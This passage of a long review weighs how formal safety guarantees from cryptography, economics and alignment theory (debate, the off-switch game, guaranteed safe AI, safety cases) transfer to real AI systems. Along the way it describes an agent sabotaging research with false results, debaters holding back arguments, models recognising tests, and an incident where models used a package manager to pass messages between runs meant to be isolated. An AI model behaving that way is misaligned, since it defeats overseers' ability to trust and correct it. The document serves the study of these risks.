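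A second bound is higher but covers fewer methods. It applies only when the agents first arrive at shared beliefs in a particular way and each bit of a message can shift the evidence only by a limited factor. The bound includes the term M × N² × D × ν, where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. Forty yes-or-no facts give more than a trillion situations, so the bound can be large even for one objective. It is smaller if the agents start with similar beliefs.

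Nayebi also estimates that two agents with limited computing power might need a number of steps about 19 trillion digits long. The figure is an upper limit for one protocol, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. The paper's proofs don't establish its claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable." They show that agents learning by sampling can miss rare situations, but reward hacking also requires that training find and exploit one of those situations.

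An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), lists conditions that make agreement more feasible:

- The objectives and situations are few, for example because a filter restricts what the AI can output.
- The agents can efficiently draw samples from their updated beliefs.
- They start with the same beliefs, or nearly so, which may be realistic for an AI trained mostly on human data. This is not enough by itself.
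- They can model one another's beliefs to some extent and remember the conversation.
- Any noise in their messages follows a smooth distribution such as a bell curve.

The later version recommends agreeing on a small set of widely shared values and focusing oversight where mistakes matter most. Nayebi's five ranked goals for a corrigible AI are one such set.

### General guarantees and worst cases

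*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) argues that even when people can specify exactly what they want from a complex AI, they generally cannot guarantee that it will comply in open-ended use. The argument relies partly on worst-case theorems, including Yao's. Großmann concedes that such theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. But Großmann considers worst-case analysis appropriate for judging a general guarantee, because such a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones.

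That argument is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. For example, Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. Existing verifiers still certify many images for small networks, because most cases need not be as hard as the worst one. Agarwal (2026), whom Großmann also cites, argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs is impossible, but describes which guarantees remain achievable.

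Großmann replies to two objections. The first is that developers could obtain quantitative guarantees by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. Großmann answers that these guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption. Verified software has failed because of the same gap between model and machine.

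The second objection is that approximate alignment may be good enough. Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfection, but points out that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and that failures can spread if AIs copy themselves. In Yao's example, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 12 days.

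Yao adds that average-case results offer little reassurance about a capable, misaligned AI, because it would search for the rare cases in which its safeguards fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise argues that alignment research must bound worst-case outcomes, and that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

These are good reasons to want more than a high average score, but they are not impossibility theorems. The harm from a one-in-a-billion failure depends on what the AI controls and whether people can correct the mistake in time. Whether an AI searches for weaknesses depends on its goals, which researchers have to investigate in the actual system.

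### Refuting a guarantee without showing danger

A single counterexample, however contrived, refutes a claim about every system. The uninstantiable signature scheme of 1998 refuted the belief that a proof with a random oracle always carries over to some real hash function, but it did not make any signature scheme in use less secure. Similarly, Yao's audit theorem refutes the claim that passing a fixed set of tests guarantees safety, and Rice's theorem refutes any claim to be able to certify every possible AI. Neither theorem makes a particular model more likely to be dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita argues for very broad limits but still says that whether the failures they allow ever occur in a deployed system is "an empirical question".

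People who rely on a general guarantee can't dismiss a counterexample just because nobody would build it. They have to narrow the guarantee, for instance to models whose whole training process they controlled, and then show that their own model qualifies. Critics who say a particular system is unsafe need evidence about that system or how its developers made it, in addition to the counterexample. The first contrived counterexample to the Fiat–Shamir transformation appeared more than 20 years before the attack on a system in use.

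## Criteria for carrying a result over to a real system

Someone who narrows a guarantee to one system must still show that the system meets the guarantee's conditions. A transfer criterion is a condition that, if met, gives reason to believe that a result proved in an idealized model also holds for a real system. Cryptographers have developed several precise criteria, and others come from learning theory and safety engineering. Meeting a criterion does not prove that a result transfers, but checking any of these criteria would have exposed some of the failures that occurred.

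### Premises that someone could refute

A security proof helps little if its main assumption restates its conclusion. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, gives the example of Alice, who designs a new signature scheme and assumes that nobody who has seen many of its signatures can produce another one. This assumption is hardly weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure.

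Naor proposed judging an assumption by how easily someone could show in public that it was false. A designer publishes a challenge. If the assumption is false, whoever can break it can also solve the challenge, and others can check the solution. Each assumption comes with a time limit t and a success rate ε, and states that no attacker who works within t succeeds with probability above ε. The categories depend mainly on the cost of checking a solution:

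| Category | Cost of checking | Example of an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows with log(1/ε) | Nobody can efficiently factor the product of two large random primes |
| Falsifiable | May grow with 1/ε | Nobody can efficiently reverse RSA encryption without the key |
| Somewhat falsifiable | The checker may have to run the solver's program | Nobody can find two numbers whose RSA encryptions differ by a set amount, even after seeing many such pairs |
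| None of these | No known challenge | Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent behind them |

If ε is one in a trillion, log₂(1/ε) is only about 40, so the gap between the top two rows is large. To refute the assumption in the bottom row, someone would need both a program that produces such pairs and a reason to believe that no other program could recover the exponent.

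The belief that a hash function is as good as a random oracle has a similar weakness, because it doesn't specify a property that an attack could violate. NIST's requirement that nobody can find two inputs with the same output is much better, since publishing one such pair would show that a function fails it. *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, a note written for a 2013 panel discussion, calls it unthinkable for a paper in complexity theory to claim a conditional result without stating the condition. People who cite a random oracle proof as evidence about a real scheme often leave out the condition.

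A refutable assumption may still be false. The assumption about quadratic equations was false, but because it was refutable, Albrecht and colleagues could show this by recovering private keys.

Arnon and Yogev list more than ten papers that prove the Fiat–Shamir transformation secure for specific protocols, using hash functions based on standard assumptions. The conditions for these results are explicit, but Arnon and Yogev write that the methods have limited practical use and are often too slow. Nearly all systems that produce short proofs for blockchains and similar uses still rely on replacing the random oracle with a hash function, a step that has not been proved secure.

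The premises of alignment arguments also vary in how easily they can be refuted. Finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of training loss would refute Bengio and colleagues' claim that such Predictors are rare. The debate theorem's premise, that people who answered every question would usually reach the right conclusion, is harder to refute. Because that process is impractical to run, researchers can show a failure only on questions whose answers are already known.

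### Letting the checked system predict its checker

The attack on the GKR-based proof system worked because the program being checked could compute the verifier's challenge, which the random oracle model had made impossible. Arnon and Yogev therefore gave every party, including that program, access to the oracle and proved a modified transformation secure. This suggests, as a general criterion, that a result should still be provable when everyone, including the system under test, can query whatever part the model idealized.

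The standard Fiat–Shamir transformation and the theorem IP = PSPACE both fail this criterion. IP = PSPACE therefore gives no reason to think that one AI is enough when some steps are human judgments. The debate theorems meet the criterion because they already let both debaters query the human.

The off-switch game idealizes the human as someone who knows the action's value, U. If the AI can learn U without asking, it does as well by deciding for itself as by deferring, so it no longer has a positive reason to leave the switch alone. Tests of AI models often rest on a similar premise. An evaluator who expects good behavior in a test to continue in real use usually assumes that the model cannot tell a test from real use, but some current models often can.

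Meeting the criterion does not protect against attacks that use more than queries. An attacker might exploit the structure of the real hash function, and a debater might exploit traits that a real judge has but an oracle lacks, as the long-winded critic in Google DeepMind's early runs did.

### How much a small error costs

No real system meets every premise exactly, so engineers need to know how much safety they lose when a premise is slightly false. A system close to the ideal may not be close to safe, and improving one premise may not help. The theory of second best, a theorem in economics, shows how this can happen.

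In the standard model of an ideal economy, several conditions hold at once, such as every price equaling the cost of making one more unit. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy.

Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars. Each unit costs $20 to make, and making it causes $50 of pollution damage that the manufacturer doesn't pay for. The net benefit to everyone is what the units are worth to buyers, minus production costs and damage:

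| Situation | Price | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (price covers the damage) | $70 | 30 | $450 |
| Monopoly | $60 | 40 | $400 |
| Competition | $20 | 80 | −$800 |

The monopoly violates two conditions, since the manufacturer has no competitors and doesn't pay for the damage its pollution causes. Introducing competition fixes the first violation but turns a gain of $400 into a loss of $800, because the monopolist's high price had limited pollution.

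The encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* concludes that once one condition fails, the best remaining option departs from all the other conditions too. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, explains that the theorem is narrower. It concerns the ratios at which desirable features trade off against one another, and applies when the features are not separable, which roughly means that the value of one depends on the levels of the others. Schwarz thinks it plausible that if total value is a sum of separate goods, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal, measured in those goods.

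The premises of safety proofs often interact. When Hossain and colleagues added weaker models to a panel of frontier models, the panel came closer to the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes but became less accurate because the new members were less competent. In the off-switch game, an AI that knows more about what people want tolerates less human error before it stops deferring to them. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* notes that reliably improving one market takes specific knowledge of that market and its relations to others. Similarly, engineers who make a system better satisfy one premise of a safety proof need to know how that premise relates to the others.

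A proven bound removes much of this guesswork. If a premise is wrong by at most η, the bound limits how much more often the system can fail. Murray's certificates include such a bound for rounding error, and the prover–estimator theorem has a similar bound for debaters who play slightly below their best, provided the argument is stable. AIXI has no general bound of this kind because, as Leike and Hutter showed, a small change in the choice of universal computer can make it behave very badly.

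The bound must also be small enough to be useful at error levels that engineers can achieve. For Nayebi's corrigible agent, if the bound on failure in one round is one in a million, the bound over ten rounds can be about 3%.

### Guarantees that survive combination

A guarantee about each part of a system may not cover the whole. The hash function MD5 processes a text block by block, using a small function to mix each block into a running result. An attacker who knows the final result can continue from there and compute the hashes of some longer texts without knowing the original one. This would be possible even if the small function were perfectly random.

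In 2004 Ueli Maurer, Renato Renner and Clemens Holenstein introduced a condition called indifferentiability, which rules out such defects. Let H be a hash function built from an ideal part f, and let R be a random oracle. An observer can query one of two pairs:

- H and f.
- R and a simulator S, which is a program that imitates f and can itself query R.

H, which is built from f, is indifferentiable from R if there is an efficient simulator S such that no efficient observer can tell the pair (H, f) from the pair (R, S) with more than negligible advantage. MD5's design fails this test because an observer can get the hash of a text, extend it by querying the second member of the pair, and compare the result with the hash of the longer text. The two always agree for (H, f). S can't reproduce this agreement because it isn't given the original text and so can't look up the matching answer in R.

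If H passes, any scheme of the usual kind that is secure with R is also secure with H:

1. Take any attacker against the scheme that uses H. The attacker may also query f.
2. Replace H with R and f with S. If this noticeably changed the attacker's success, the scheme and the attacker together would be an observer who could tell the pairs apart.
3. The attacker and the simulator together therefore form an attacker against the scheme that uses R, with nearly the same chance of success.
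4. By assumption, no such attacker succeeds.

The proof still treats f as ideal. Once real code replaces f, the impossibility result of 1998 applies again.

In 2011 Thomas Ristenpart, Hovav Shacham and Thomas Shrimpton found that the conclusion can fail even when f is ideal. In their example, a client stores a large file with a server and wants to check that the server has kept it. The client sends a random challenge, and the server must return the hash of the file followed by the challenge. With a random oracle, a server that has deleted the file can't answer. But some hash functions that are indifferentiable from a random oracle reduce the file to a short intermediate value before they process the challenge. The server can keep that value, delete the file and still answer every challenge.

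The failure of the storage check does not contradict the proof, because the proof treats the attacker and simulator as one program with one memory. In the check, the attacker acts in two stages, before and after the challenge, and may carry only a little information from one to the other. The simulator may need to remember more than that. Ristenpart and colleagues showed that the composition theorem holds for single-stage attacks but not for all multi-stage attacks.

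*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for AI systems in place of a theorem. Developers first argue that each subsystem, such as an AI agent with a monitor, is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. They then look for interactions between subsystems that could cause one, and argue that these are also unlikely. This procedure depends on people thinking of the harmful interactions, and Verdi's developers missed one when they overlooked the limits of their server's memory.

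### Testing the assembled system

A test of the whole system can reveal a false premise that nobody has listed. For example, Kohli's test of a whole panel of judges showed that their errors were not independent, which testing the judges one at a time can't show.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calculates how much testing is enough under certain conditions. It represents people's intentions as a large population of requirements, each with its own way of scoring mistakes, its own source of test cases, and a threshold for the acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern ordinary roads and another collisions in hazardous situations. If a single average covered all driving, a car could make up for hitting rare obstacles by imitating human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads.

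Let r be the system's average loss on a requirement and τ the threshold, both between 0 and 1. The violation is (r − τ)² if r is above τ, and otherwise 0. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as the average violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over those used in training. To estimate the gap to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

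N = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements and run 1/ε test cases on each, and then to do the same amount of testing on the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test cases. For ε = 0.01, it takes about 350,000 requirements and 70 million test cases, although the paper also describes a method whose number of test cases grows more slowly.

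The result holds for a model of any size, which makes it unusually practical for modern neural networks. But it applies only if developers draw the new requirements independently, from the same population as the training requirements, and stop changing the model before they test it. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements. Even then, the result limits only the average violation, so the model could still violate a few requirements badly.

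The result also covers only the requirements that people have represented. Running more of Anthropic's earlier tests, for example, would not have exposed how Claude Mythos 5 behaved when the signs of simulation were mixed. If a model recognizes tests, its behavior on test cases may also differ from its behavior in use. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend, and when learning will carry over to requirements the model has never seen.

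### A safety case built on a debate theorem

No single criterion establishes that a system is safe, so someone has to combine the evidence. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new behavior at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

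*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* turns the prover–estimator theorem into such an argument. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the operators reset the data center. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four claims:

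1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. When the debaters play that well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising past a limit ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim restricts the argument to low-stakes uses. If one decision can cause at most ρ damage and the developers retrain the agent every k decisions, ρ × k must be small compared with everything at stake. Buhl and colleagues assume conservatively that every error is as harmful as possible, then argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make in one run.

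Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, so about ten errors are expected. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is about one in four million. If it takes only ten, the chance is more than half. Independence is doubtful for an agent that intends harm. Over 1,000 runs, the same average rate allows 10,000 errors, and the agent could make them all in one run. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works only if runs cannot coordinate.

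They also say that the claim about training still needs a proof that good debaters with realistic computing power exist, and that they have only weak evidence that training could find such debaters. The stable win rates in the DeepMind experiment are the kind of evidence they want that training has settled, but not that it has settled near the best strategies, which the claim also requires.

One test Buhl and colleagues suggest for exploration hacking is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it was probably not holding back its best arguments. A large fall would count against the premise that it was not holding back, so this premise comes close to meeting Naor's standard.

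The claim about mistakes relies on comparing debate with an impractical process in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. Buhl and colleagues expect systematic human error to be among the hardest problems. They also note that a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim might not notice. They leave the evidence for stability blank in their diagram of the argument.

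They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. That is fair, and later experiments have not changed the assessment much. The last two claims fail altogether in a high-stakes setting, where a few errors could be catastrophic.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and others can check the proof. This approach requires fewer assumptions about training than the debate argument does, because the verifier examines the finished system, but it relies much more heavily on the world model.

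*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post on LessWrong, makes this point about a related guarantee from the 2025 conference paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio and others. The paper's system weighs many theories of the world by how well they fit the data, and judges an action by the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible. Suppose the plausible theories put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. The system then uses 2%, which is a safe estimate if one of these theories is true. But if the true theory was left out and the real chance is 40%, the estimate is far too low.

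According to the same post, formal safety arguments for capable AI tend to share this structure, and checking whether the theories include an adequate one is the original safety problem in another form. The guarantee also requires harm to be a yes-or-no matter to which every theory assigns a probability. How to do this for statements in ordinary language is an open problem.

The post says that a wrong model "voids the guarantee entirely", which is too strong if someone can bound the error. If the model's probability for every possible event is within η of the real one, then

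real chance of harm ≤ modeled chance of harm + η.

But η has to be about as small as the risk. With a modeled risk of one in a million and an η of 1%, the bound is slightly above 1%, about 10,000 times the modeled risk. Murray could bound the relevant error because precise standards govern how a chip rounds numbers. No such standard exists for city traffic or a company's employees, so guaranteed safe AI looks most promising for narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* also expresses doubt that anyone can give strong assurances about language model systems, because their developers didn't design them for formal verification.

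### Deciding what the system is

Before any of these methods can start, someone has to decide what they are assuring. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), safety engineers draw a system boundary around the parts they are responsible for, usually those they control, and treat everything else as the environment. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too small, and the engineers have to answer for risks they can't control if it is too large. They also specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which they claim the system is safe. They usually consider harm from intended use but not deliberate attacks.

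The warning station at Thule failed because its designers' model of the environment left out the moon. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the intended conditions included isolation from the internet, but a configuration error removed it. Engineers could at least state both conditions clearly in advance.

Long argues that the engineers' methods are harder to apply to highly capable AI. Doing so immediately raises scientific questions that researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, have not answered. So it is unclear how to use the methods on such systems, or whether they work at all.

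*Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's models turned an internal package manager into a message board during cybersecurity evaluations. They used it to share discoveries across runs that were supposed to be independent. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole communicating group. An evaluator who drew the agent's boundary around a single run would have missed the sharing, and a safety case that assumes runs are isolated, like the one based on debate, would have relied on a false assumption.

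### The alignment arguments against the criteria

The table compares three families of alignment arguments. "Open" marks a point that the published arguments leave unsettled.

| Criterion | Deference to a human | Reasoners with unlimited computing power | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could refute the premises | Partly. A trial period can expose a wrong model of the human, but Carey describes an error it would miss | Partly. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that they are rare | Partly. Questions with known answers can expose human error, but the full process is too expensive to run |
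| The result survives when every party can query the idealized part | No for the off-switch game, if the AI can learn U by itself | No for AIXI, whose hypotheses exclude a world with a second AIXI | Yes for the 2018 and 2023 theorems |
| A small error has a bounded cost | Yes in one round of Nayebi's model, but the bound grows rapidly over many rounds | No for AIXI. For the Predictor, nobody can compute the bound directly | Yes for prover–estimator debate, but only for very small errors and stable arguments |
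| The guarantee survives combination | Partly. Nayebi's proof covers new agents that inherit the same scores | Open. Bengio and colleagues assume that many small risks add up to an acceptable total | Open. Buhl and colleagues treat the agent and its advisory copy together as a separate claim |
| Tests of the whole system support it | Open | Open | Mixed. Small models failed to learn prover–estimator debate, while a simpler form of debate improved training on math problems |
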